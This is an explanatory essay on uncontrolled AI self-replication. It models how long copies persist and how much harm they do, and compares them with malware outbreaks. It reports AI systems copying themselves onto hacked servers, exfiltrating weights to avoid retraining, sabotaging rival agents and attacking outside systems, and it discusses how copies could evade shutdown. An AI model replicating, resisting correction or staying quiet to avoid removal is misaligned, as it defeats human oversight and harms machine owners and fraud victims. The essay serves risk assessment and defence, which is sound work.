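# Persistence and Harm in Assessing Uncontrolled AI Replication

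## What uncontrolled AI replication is

Uncontrolled AI replication occurs when an AI system makes and runs copies of itself that no person or organisation directs or can readily stop. The mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could replicate itself (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Malicious software, or malware, has copied itself for decades by repeating a fixed routine. The newer concern is language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because they can now operate computers and work through problems without a script.

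Two papers from 2026 made uncontrolled AI replication more than a theoretical concern. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, in which language models broke into deliberately weak test servers and set up working copies of themselves there. Those copies then did the same to the next server. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), by two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that small models may be months away from replicating across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

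### What a running copy needs

A language model's core is a large file of numbers, the model weights, which developers produce by training. The file does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and uses it to turn input text into output text, which engineers call inference. Large models generally need graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, with enough memory to hold the weights. One model that Air and colleagues used, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two data-centre GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Smaller Qwen models run on one older GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. Pan and colleagues saw some successful replication with models of 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), which are small enough to run on a personal computer.

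Inference produces only text, so a model needs a program around it to act on the world. Researchers call this program a scaffold or harness. The program sends the model a goal and a description of the current situation, and the model returns text that includes a command. The program runs the command on the computer and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A model joined to such a program is an agent. The agent also needs instructions that state its goal, and often notes from earlier work that serve as memory. Finally, it needs a computer to run on, which requires money to rent one, a password to somebody's account, or illicit entry to somebody's machine.

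A copy is one running instance of all this together. Pan and colleagues' working definition of self-replication requires the system to create a "running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions, on a device it can reach. The copy has to keep working if the original stops, and it has to be able to make further copies. Installing a different model does not count, so part of what Air and colleagues observed falls short of self-replication. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and cannot transfer their own weights, so in those trials they set up a working agent on the target that used a Qwen model instead.

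### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The field's usual name for this concern, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023), which studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". The resources supply the machines that the copies run on. Adaptation distinguishes ARA from ordinary malware, because a fixed program stops spreading once the conditions its author planned for disappear, whereas an agent may find another way to spread. In Zhou and Freeman's example, an AI replicator could work out how to use unfamiliar hardware without a programmer having prepared for it.

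A 2023 essay by a researcher at ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, tried to turn the idea into a threshold. *Autonomous replication and adaptation* describes a hypothetical system in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine (a software-defined computer running inside a physical one), an internet connection, its own weights and scaffold, and some money. The system meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, cope with moderate changes such as a website closing, and become "plausibly resilient to opposition". The test is the same whether the system reached the data centre through theft, a leak or an escape.

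The essay's author conceded that no laboratory could directly test whether a system would avoid shutdown in practice. The threshold therefore requires only a few copies, on the assumption that a few could become many, and only plausible resilience. These are cautious assumptions for a safety test, but they leave open how well a population would survive active efforts to remove it. A later benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), scores a model's ability to copy itself on one scale and the ability of its copies to persist on another.

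ARA became a standard worry because replicating systems could be hard to shut down. An operator can stop a faulty program by turning off the machine it runs on, but if copies run on machines that belong to different owners in different countries, somebody has to find and disable every one. Air and colleagues write that there would be "no single off switch", and Zhou and Freeman make the same point about household devices, where they expect replication to be slow, with the population doubling over a period of days. Incomplete removal only delays the population's growth. If a population doubled every three days and defenders removed all but one of 128 copies, it would reach 128 again after 21 days, provided that the supply of vulnerable machines stayed the same.

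Much of the disagreement is about that last condition. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said after the May experiments that the world was nearing the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quoted both his remark and a sceptic who likened the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Each of their targets had one easy flaw and no defensive layers, and the agents knew the target's address in advance. The researchers expect that finding exposed servers with suitable GPUs would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Whether an existing population of AI copies can be shut down is a separate question from how hard it is to start one.

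### Stolen weights, open weights and text files

How far the off switch is really missing depends on what a copy needs in order to keep running, and on who supplies it.

The first case is a copy made from a developer's stolen weights. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the models. To run one elsewhere, a thief or the model itself would have to move a very large, guarded file out of the company and then find hardware able to run it. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. These are serious obstacles, but a copy that got past them would have a leading model's full abilities, and the developer could not stop it by closing its own service.

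An agent doesn't need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run them. It can copy the file from machine to machine or download it again from a public site. In some of Palisade's trials, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, although nobody had suggested it. Once the transfer is complete, the copy needs suitable hardware but nothing from the company that trained the model. Few internet-facing servers have the right GPUs. Zhou and Freeman's work bears on this limit because they tested cheap devices instead of data-centre machines. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 hardware types they tried.

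An agent can also replicate without moving any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes this possibility for agents built on OpenClaw, a free and widely used agent framework. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold the personality and instructions that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Even with the agent's history and to-do lists, the files would rarely exceed a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. The agent copies them to another server, which can be an ordinary low-end machine, then starts the framework there and sends its requests over the internet to a commercial model.

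An agent that doesn't carry its own model depends on whoever runs the model it uses. Pan and colleagues mainly tested open models because, if OpenAI shut down the server behind one of its models, an agent relying on it and every copy of that agent would stop together. The provider therefore has something close to an off switch. It is imperfect because the agent can move to another company's model or an open-weight one, and because the provider must first distinguish the agent's requests from those of legitimate customers. The essay rates the danger well below that of escaped weights and closer to that of computer viruses, but expects it to arrive sooner.

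In these cases, the stronger AI is not always the one that survives more easily. An agent made of text files may use one of the best models in the world, but only for as long as a provider serves it. A small open-weight model running on a television box is much weaker, but no company can cut it off.

### Who starts it, and whether a system would

Air and colleagues separate two threat models, which are stated accounts of who or what causes harm, by what route and under what conditions. In one, a person deliberately releases a self-replicating agent. In the other, an AI system begins to replicate without anyone telling it to. The division follows a broader one that Grey and Segerie (2025) draw in *The AI Risk Spectrum* between misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They warn that real cases often mix the two. A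 fraudster might release a replicating agent to run scams and then lose the ability to control or recall it. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting alone.

Who starts the replication also determines which evidence matters. Ability is whether a system can replicate when it tries, and tendency (also called propensity) is whether it would try. Most experiments measure ability. Palisade's researchers, for example, told their agents to break in and copy themselves. When a person starts the replication, that person supplies the motive, so the model's tendency matters only because it might refuse. Refusals offer some protection but are not dependable. The largest Qwen model declined in 77 of 124 attempts on the first target, and Air and colleagues found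 its refusals inconsistent. When an AI system starts replicating on its own, it needs both the ability and the tendency.

There is less evidence on whether models tend to replicate, and the results vary with the situation. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was further trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%. Air and colleagues also cite the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts at replication, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports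 no harmful or spontaneous behaviour of any sort in the institute's tests.

Those tests predate the models of 2026. In August of that year, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* that competing Claude agents in controlled tests sabotaged their rivals and escalated to self-replicating malware. This is a worrying sign about how agents behave under competition, but it is weaker evidence that they tend to self-replicate, because the malware copies the agent only if it carries the agent's instructions and either the agent's model or access to a model.

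### Terms from the study of malware

Much of the evidence on how long unwanted software survives comes from computer security, and so does the vocabulary. Gizmodo's *A Fundamentally New Threat* distinguishes a worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself, from a virus, which needs a person to do something such as open an infected file. The article describes a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built around an open-source language model. They released it in an isolated network, where it devised a separate attack for each machine. A worm that carries a model's weights and runs them on the machines it enters is also a case of AI replication. Some writers use "AI worm" more loosely, for a malicious prompt that passes between AI applications while the models stay where they are.

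A botnet is a set of hijacked machines that someone normally directs to act together, for instance to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Nobody directs uncontrolled AI replication, but copies that coordinated with one another could use their machines the same way.

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion and its discovery. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. Each replication in their trials took 30 to 60 minutes, so they conclude that copies could multiply faster than defenders could respond by hand. The comparison supports this only loosely, because Mandiant's figure covers intrusions into organisations in general, and an agent that moves a hundred gigabytes and keeps a GPU busy may be easier to notice than a quiet human intruder. On the other hand, the median leaves out intrusions that were never discovered, so it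 may understate how long intrusions go unnoticed.

A long dwell time shows that an intruder went unnoticed, and a worm's fast spread shows that many machines were open to it, but neither shows how much damage followed. Similarly, evidence that an AI system can replicate and adapt autonomously leaves open how much damage it would do. Finding resources, copying itself and adapting help a system keep going, but the outcomes feared in the ARC Evals essay, such as an AI system that commands billions of dollars or gets better at designing biological weapons, require further abilities.

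## Persistence and harm as separate quantities

An assessment needs separate estimates of how long copies last and how much damage they do, because one copy can run for a year without damaging anything and another can do great damage in its first hour.

Persistence is the ability of a copy, or a population of copies, to keep running. It depends on avoiding removal, replacing copies lost to removal or failure, and covering running costs. A copy avoids removal when nobody finds it, or when the people who find it cannot switch it off. Replacing lost copies requires new machines and a working installation on each one. Running costs include hardware, electricity and, for an agent that relies on a commercial model, a charge for each request. A copy on a hijacked machine shifts most of these costs to the machine's owner, while a copy on a rented server stops running soon after the payments end.

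An AI can persist by replicating quickly or by having copies that last a long time. Copies that last only two days can still form a lasting population if each starts more than one successor in that time. A single copy that never replicates may run for years on a forgotten server whose owner keeps paying the bill.

Harm capacity is the damage a copy can do. Some damage builds up over time, as with fraud, spam or the theft of computing power, and is naturally measured per copy per day. Other damage comes from a single act, such as deleting a company's database, and hardly depends on how long the copy runs afterwards. Harm capacity is an upper limit on actual damage, because a copy may never use its abilities.

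| | Low harm capacity | High harm capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Low persistence | A copy on a rented server sends spam for a day, until its prepaid credit runs out. | A copy deletes a hospital's patient records within an hour, and technicians unplug its machine that afternoon. |
| High persistence | Copies run for months on thousands of television boxes and do nothing except use electricity and bandwidth. | A population of copies survives for months and steals from bank accounts throughout. |

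*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of axes, severity and persistence. The group, Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and plotted the 12 most concrete ones on these axes. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and any process it has set off. This definition is broader than the persistence of copies. An engineered pandemic would keep spreading after every copy of the AI system had stopped, so it would rank as persistent even if the system lasted only a day.

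The graph can't show whether persistence and harm are correlated. Stix and colleagues used each scenario's estimated economic cost as a stand-in for severity, then used the same figure for persistence because the scenarios gave too little detail for a separate estimate. Every point therefore lies on one diagonal line, and no scenario could appear as severe but brief, or as mild but lasting. They acknowledge that the two costs can differ, but consider them nearly equal for the 12 scenarios they plotted.

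### A simple population model

Two rates are enough for a first estimate of persistence. The copying rate, b, is the number of new working copies that each existing copy produces per day. The removal rate, d, is the share of running copies that shut down per day, for whatever reason. If both rates stay constant and the population starts with N₀ copies, the expected number of copies after t days is

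N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where e is the constant 2.718. The population grows when b is larger than d and shrinks when it is smaller. A copy lasts 1/d days on average and produces b new copies on each of them, so it makes b/d copies in its lifetime. This ratio is the reproduction number, and growth requires a value above 1.

Damage that builds up over time depends on how many copies run and for how long. One copy running for one day is a copy-day. When b is below d, the population eventually dies out, and adding up N(t) until then gives an expected total of N₀/(d − b) copy-days. Expected damage is that total multiplied by the average damage per copy-day.

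Suppose 100 copies are running and the removal rate is 0.1 per day, so a copy lasts ten days on average. The outcome then depends on the copying rate.

| Copying rate per day | Reproduction number | Expected copies on day 30 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1,000 copy-days |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 55 | 5,000 copy-days |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 182 | No limit: the population doubles about every 35 days |

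At a copying rate of 0.08, the copies fail to replace themselves, but they still accumulate five times as many copy-days as a population that never copies. The 100 founders leave about 400 descendants before the last one stops. The median time until the last copy stops is about 170 days, compared with about 50 days without copying.

If each copy-day causes $50 in fraud losses, the first population does $50,000 of damage and the second $250,000. If the damage per copy-day is zero, none of the three populations does any harm, not even the one that grows without limit. The reproduction number shows how many copies to expect, but the damage per copy-day has to come from other evidence.

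These are averages, and small populations can stray far from them. With a copying rate of 0.12 and a removal rate of 0.1, the line descended from a single escaped copy has a five in six probability (d/b) of eventually dying out by chance, even though the reproduction number is above 1. With 100 founders, the probability that every line dies out is about one in 80 million. An isolated escape that dies out is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would.

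Running costs affect both the removal rate and the copying rate, because a copy that can't pay for its machine stops running and a copy without savings can't rent a second one. Suppose the removal rate of 0.1 consists of 0.05 from discovery, 0.03 from unpaid bills and 0.02 from technical failures. If the copies start earning enough to pay their bills, the removal rate falls to 0.07. At a copying rate of 0.08, the reproduction number then rises from 0.8 to 1.14, so the population grows instead of shrinking, even though the discovery rate hasn't changed.

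*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives the same growth equation in a form closer to what an experiment can measure. It breaks the copying rate into the time an agent's attempt to add members takes, the probability q that the attempt succeeds, and the average number of members κ that a success adds. If the population loses a fraction μ of its members during each attempt, it grows only when q is larger than μ/κ. For example, if a success adds two members and a fifth of the population disappears during each attempt, more than 10% of attempts must succeed for the population to grow.

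Crawley and Tanaka count a new member only if it is active and can help add others. They also count already-running AI systems that the agents recruit. Recruitment can enlarge the group just as copying does, though it isn't replication in the strict sense.

### Acts that take time

For damage done in a single act, total copy-days matter less than whether one copy lasts long enough to finish the act. If the act needs T uninterrupted days, a copy survives that long with probability e^(−dT), where d is the daily removal rate. At a rate of 0.1 per day, that probability is 5% for a 30-day act, 74% for a 3-day act and 99.6% for a one-hour act. Faster removal can protect against slow acts, but it does almost nothing to stop those that finish within an hour, so defenders have to prevent them in advance.

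The formula gives only the chance that the copy is still running. The copy also needs the skill to succeed, so a 30-day project that a surviving copy would complete one time in ten has an overall chance of success of about 0.5%.

When a single success is enough to cause harm, a population of copies can be dangerous even if nearly all of them fail. If 100 copies each begin the 30-day project and their removals are independent, about five should last the full period, and the chance that at least one does is above 99%.

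### Where the assumptions fail

Independence is probably the weakest assumption. Removals often happen together, because an investigator who has identified one copy can look for others like it, and a provider that closes an account stops every copy on it. In the extreme case, a single event removes all 100 copies at once, with the same rate of 0.1 per day. The expected total without copying is still 1,000 copy-days, but the chance that at least one copy lasts 30 days drops from above 99% to 5%. Two populations with the same average removal rate can therefore have very different risks of a slow, damaging act.

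The removal rate also varies between copies. If half of the 100 copies face a rate of 0.19 per day and the other half a rate of 0.01, the average at the start is still 0.1. Without further copying, the expected total is about 5,300 copy-days, compared with 1,000 if every copy faced a rate of 0.1, and about 37 copies remain on day 30 instead of 5. Defenders remove the exposed copies early, which leaves the ones in obscure places. A removal rate measured in the first week would therefore make the population look much less persistent than it is.

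Both rates can change with the size of the population. Copying slows as vulnerable machines run out, and a larger population may be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka explore the opposite effect, in which agents that share discoveries and divide up the work succeed more often as their number rises. In one of their illustrations, 16 collaborating agents succeed in 10% of attempts while growth requires 20%, so the group shrinks. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4% in relative terms. At about 463 agents the group reaches the 20% it needs, and above that size it grows, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

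If growth depends on collaboration, defenders wouldn't have to remove every agent. They would only need to push the population below the threshold, after which it would decline without further effort. We don't know how far this applies to real agents. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy model, and it leaves out scarce machines and the higher visibility of large groups. They note that OpenAI's published data on groups of agents in cybersecurity tasks stops at 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

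New copies may also keep arriving from outside. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that a steady supply of new members can sustain a population in which every line is dying out. With a daily copying rate of 0.08 and a daily removal rate of 0.1, five arrivals a day would eventually hold the population at about 250 copies. A reproduction number below 1 is therefore reassuring only if arrivals have stopped, which is far from certain when anyone can download an open-weight model and release another agent.

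Finally, the formula for single acts assumes that a copy's work disappears with it. But an agent that stores its notes where its successors can read them may pass on a half-finished project, which can then continue as long as any descendant is running. At the same two rates, there is about a 20% chance that the copy or any of its descendants is still running after 30 days, compared with 5% for the copy itself. The OpenClaw agents described earlier should be able to hand over work easily, because their history and to-do lists are text files.

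### Three questions about one kind of agent

*Personality Self-Replicators*, the essay about those agents, covers persistence and harm separately. Its author asks how hard it is to prevent such an agent from replicating, how hard the agent would be to shut down, and how much harm it would do if it kept running.

Uncontrolled replication looks difficult to prevent. Current models can easily carry out the copying, and several hosting companies offer free machines that would be good enough. Earning money is harder, but people have already set up agents to earn their own income through prediction markets, gig work and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these ventures fail, but the author expects more to succeed as models improve.

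How hard it would be to shut down a replicating agent is an open question. Hosting companies can close its server, model providers can refuse its requests, and payment companies can block its funds. The author estimates that shutdown would range from simple, for an agent on an ordinary commercial host, to very difficult, for one that uses an open-weight model on a distributed network that no single company controls. Even a large effort may not stop an agent permanently. The essay cites Emotet, a malware network that was spreading again within a year of a 2021 police operation by eight countries.

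The harms the essay lists are cryptocurrency scams, phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), spam, and the use of other people's computing power and bandwidth. The author expects losses of money, time and trust, as with computer viruses, but thinks a threat to civilisation unlikely. An agent of this kind could therefore belong in the bottom-left cell of the table, with high persistence and fairly low harm capacity. Because it is easy to start, hard to be sure of stopping, and modest in its effects, it calls for work on shutdown more than alarm about catastrophe. A single danger rating would hide both this combination and the response it calls for.

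The author offers these three answers as preliminary thoughts, and none rests on a measurement. The essay proposes tests that would help. One would check whether an agent can keep itself running for, say, a week, which corresponds roughly to the removal rate. Another would check whether it can create further copies, which corresponds roughly to the copying rate. A week is a short trial, however, since a copy facing a removal rate of 0.1 per day would pass about half the time.

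Persistence and harm are separate quantities, but harm can affect persistence. According to the essay, an agent that does no visible harm is "not likely to stand out much" among ordinary web applications, so a harmful agent may be removed faster. An agent that does more damage per day can therefore do less in total. Suppose a quiet copy does $10 of damage a day and has a removal rate of 0.02 per day, while an aggressive copy does $100 a day and has a removal rate of 0.5. On average, the quiet copy lasts 50 days and does $500 of damage in total, while the aggressive one lasts two days and does $200.

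The way an agent persists can also cause harm. If it pays its bills through fraud, the scam that keeps it running also harms the victims. Even an idle copy on a hijacked machine uses some of the owner's electricity. A population that does exactly zero damage per copy-day is useful for showing that persistence and harm differ, but few real populations would be like that.

### Survival as a means to later harm

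The main objection to separating the two quantities is that survival gives an AI system time to become dangerous. On this view, a harmless population that nobody can remove is already a serious problem because its capacity for harm may grow.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their assigned task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

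Amodei's argument depends on both persistence and harm, since the botnet has to last and the agents have to be more capable than those in the incident. But the original agents don't have to survive. He expects the greater abilities to come from general progress in AI, so the dangerous group could be a new one. The objection to separating persistence from harm concerns a different sequence, in which the copies that survive today do the damage later. They could do so if they adapt, or if they switch to a stronger model when one becomes available.

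The population model can include a delay before harm begins. Suppose the copies in the worked example do no damage for 90 days and then acquire a harmful ability. After that date, the population that never copies would have an expected 0.12 copy-days left, and the one with a copying rate of 0.08 would have about 830. The one with a rate of 0.12 would have about 605 copies on day 90 and would still be growing. Delay therefore makes persistence more important, and the objection is much stronger when copies can replace themselves than when they can't.

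But the 90 days are an assumption. Neither b nor d contains information about whether copies will gain a harmful ability, how soon, or whether defenders will improve in the meantime. The same growth curve fits a population that remains a nuisance for years and one that becomes dangerous in its fourth month. A high reproduction number is a reason to take the objection seriously, but it can't show that the later harm will occur.

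## What malware shows about survival and damage

The population model requires a copying rate and a removal rate, and malware is the closest analogue to a self-replicating AI system for which researchers have measured such rates over several years. Some malware programs have survived for years with little effect, while others have done enormous damage in a day.

Successful malware tends to spread quickly while vulnerable machines are plentiful and peak when they run out. Defenders respond with a patch, a software update that closes the flaw, or with a takedown, in which they seize the servers that control the malware. Neither response removes the malware from machines that already have it, so some infections can last for years.

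### Counting infected machines

The machines in a botnet regularly contact a command server, which the operators use to send orders. Defenders who gain control of the server's web domain can redirect those contacts to their own computer, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole cuts the machines off from their operators and logs every attempt to connect, so a takedown often produces the best available measurement of a botnet's size.

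However, the log lists internet addresses, and one machine may use many. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied the sinkhole records of Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in 2008. A German household's address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could stay the same for months. In 2009 the sinkhole recorded 223 million different addresses, far more than any estimate of the number of machines.

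Published totals for Conficker differ. The industry group that fought the worm once counted 4.6 million addresses, but one of its members said in Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* that the true number of infections could be higher or lower, partly because many machines in a company can share one address. eWeek reported more than 7 million addresses in late October 2009, and *Conficker and beyond* cites estimates of 7 million to 15 million machines.

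Asghari and colleagues avoided much of the problem by counting the addresses that appeared in an average hour. This method misses machines that are switched off, but it rarely counts the same machine twice. It gives a poor estimate of the total number of infected machines but a fairly dependable estimate of how fast that number declines.

### Conficker's long remainder

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, and by then the worm's creators had added other ways for it to spread, including infected USB sticks. Microsoft, security companies and internet registries formed the Conficker Working Group, which blocked or registered the domains that infected machines would contact, cutting most of the botnet off from its creators.

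Two small errors by the group in March 2009 let the malware's authors regain part of the botnet. In April they used that part to sell a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. Police later arrested several people linked to the scheme, which had taken $72 million. Apart from this episode, the malware's authors made little use of the botnet. *Conficker* (Prince, 2010) described the months that followed as silent and quoted a security researcher who called it a "headless botnet".

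Conficker kept spreading by itself. According to Asghari and colleagues, infections peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after Microsoft had patched the flaw and almost two years after defenders had taken over the domains. The peak probably came when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. After that, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines still carried the worm after six years, and CyberScoop reported in 2017 that the security company Trend Micro was still finding it.

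A decline of 37% a year is about 0.13% a day, so the population halved roughly every 18 months. The removal rate in the earlier worked example, 0.1 per day (10%), is nearly 80 times as high. Conficker's actual removal rate must have been somewhat above 0.13% a day, because some cleaned machines caught the worm again and a sinkhole measures only the net change.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes in which internet providers warned customers whose machines were infected. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker declined no faster in these countries than elsewhere. They suggest that some providers may have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, Conficker is a real example of the pattern described in the previous section, in which harmless copies last longer because people have little reason to remove them.

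Long survival added little to the direct damage. About a million or more machines carried the worm at any given time from February 2009 to September 2014, for a total of about two billion machine-days. The $72 million therefore comes to less than four cents per machine per day. This figure excludes what companies spent on cleaning their networks, for which there is no good total.

A Conficker infection was a sign that a machine was open to other attackers. About 15% of the IP addresses in the sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. A stricter day-by-day comparison reduced the overlap to 6%, still far more than chance would produce, given how rare both infections were.

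### Damage within days

WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms released in 2017, had the opposite profile. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May and within days had encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, demanded payment to restore them, and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the outbreak on the first day by registering a web domain that the worm checked before encrypting anything. The British government later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of WannaCry's worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion, depending on the assumptions used.

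NotPetya followed on 27 June and did most of its damage within hours. It resembled ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It reached its first victims through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread through the internal networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) cites more than $10 billion in damage from NotPetya. The figure is a White House estimate that the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in 2018, and nobody has published the calculation behind it. Even if the estimate is several times too high, NotPetya cost its victims far more in a few days than Conficker's scareware earned in total.

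Faster removal would have helped little. At a removal rate of 0.5 per day, a copy lasts two days on average and has a 98% chance of surviving the hour it might need to encrypt a machine. Prevention could have worked, because about two months before WannaCry, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that both worms used.

WannaCry also kept spreading after it had become mostly harmless. It did its damage within days, but two years later, in 2019, the security company Sophos was still blocking millions of its infection attempts a month. Nearly all came from altered versions whose encryption no longer worked.

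### Botnets that kept attacking

Mirai combined survival with repeated damage. It appeared in August 2016 and took over cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. Its operators used them for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. An attack that October on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that Mirai peaked at about 600,000 infected devices, based on the traffic these devices sent to unused internet addresses while scanning for others to infect.

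Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so restarting a device removed it, but other infected devices could reinfect that device within minutes. The population of infections lasted because Mirai copied itself quickly, even though each copy could be short-lived.

Mirai's code remained in use after its creators were caught because they had published it in September 2016 for anyone to download. By the time they pleaded guilty in December 2017, other criminals had built their own versions. One descendant, Rapper Bot, carried out attacks from at least 2021 against targets in more than 80 countries, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*.

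Emotet survived through its operators. It began in 2014 as a tool for stealing bank passwords and grew into a business that sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. When police seized its servers in January 2021, the US Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in under ten months and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. In April, police used the seized servers to delete the malware from victims' machines, which most takedowns don't do. But Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines it already controlled.

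Even near-complete removal was therefore temporary, because people who could rebuild the botnet were still free. In the population model, they correspond to an outside source of new copies.

### Television boxes

Many of the largest recent botnets consist of cheap Android television boxes. The botnets' operators often earn money from residential proxies, which route customers' traffic through household internet connections so that it seems to come from an ordinary home.

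BADBOX is a family of malware that often comes already installed on TV boxes. Zorz (2026) reports in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* that HUMAN, a company that investigates advertising fraud, observed 74,000 infected devices after the first version was discovered in 2023, and that BADBOX 2.0 infected more than 10 million in 2025. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since the two figures come from different investigations.

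Defenders acted against BADBOX repeatedly. NCSC Ireland, the country's cybersecurity agency, records that the German government took over command servers in December 2024 and that Shadowserver, a non-profit security group, has sinkholed nearly 3 million devices since March 2025. Google blocked related apps and sued the operators. Even so, in November 2026 HUMAN had to disrupt BADBOX 3.0, whose operators had reused parts of both earlier versions. At its peak, the new operation generated about 40 billion ad requests a day, and the ads played in windows hidden from the boxes' owners. This figure measures activity, and no reliable total exists for advertisers' losses.

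Malware installed at the factory doesn't have to copy itself. The infected population can grow through sales of new boxes, even with a reproduction number close to zero. It shrinks only when owners replace their boxes or someone removes the malware remotely.

Two other takedowns in 2026 were on a similar scale. In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to a proxy service behind Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. In late October, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google predicts in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) that the operation will also cut criminals' access to at least 10 million other devices. That figure is a prediction rather than a count, and the devices may not have been cleaned. The founder of Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy services, told Krebs on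 Security in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) that the 1.3 million figure was "highly conservative".

GreedyRat, another television-box botnet, shows how little a large botnet may earn. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) reports findings by XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, which saw more than 450,000 active devices on one of the operators' accounts and estimated their income at about $70,000 a month, or at most half a cent per box per day. The traffic that passes through the boxes could harm its victims by much more than the operators earn.

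Aisuru and Kimwolf, two related botnets, were far more disruptive. Aisuru emerged in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking denial-of-service attacks by mid-2025. In October 2025, its operators used it to start Kimwolf, which spread mainly among TV boxes.

XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* describes a rare direct measurement of a botnet's size. XLab took over one of Kimwolf's command domains and saw 1.83 million addresses on 4 December 2025 and 2.7 million over three days, although many of these belonged to the same devices. Because XLab could observe only part of the command system, it believed that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices. US court documents give a figure of over one million, while Synthient reported more than two million, according to Security Affairs' *Authorities arrest 23-year-old accused of running the Kimwolf botnet*.

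XLab's daily count then fell by almost nine in ten within days, to about 200,000, because the operators had moved their infected machines to new command servers that XLab could not observe. The drop was not evidence that the machines had been cleaned.

Kimwolf's attacks are just as hard to measure. XLab counted 1.7 billion attack commands in three days of November 2025 and suspected they had little real effect. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* refers to more than 25,000 commands from Kimwolf and more than 200,000 from Aisuru, so the two counts of Kimwolf's commands must measure different things. Some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars.

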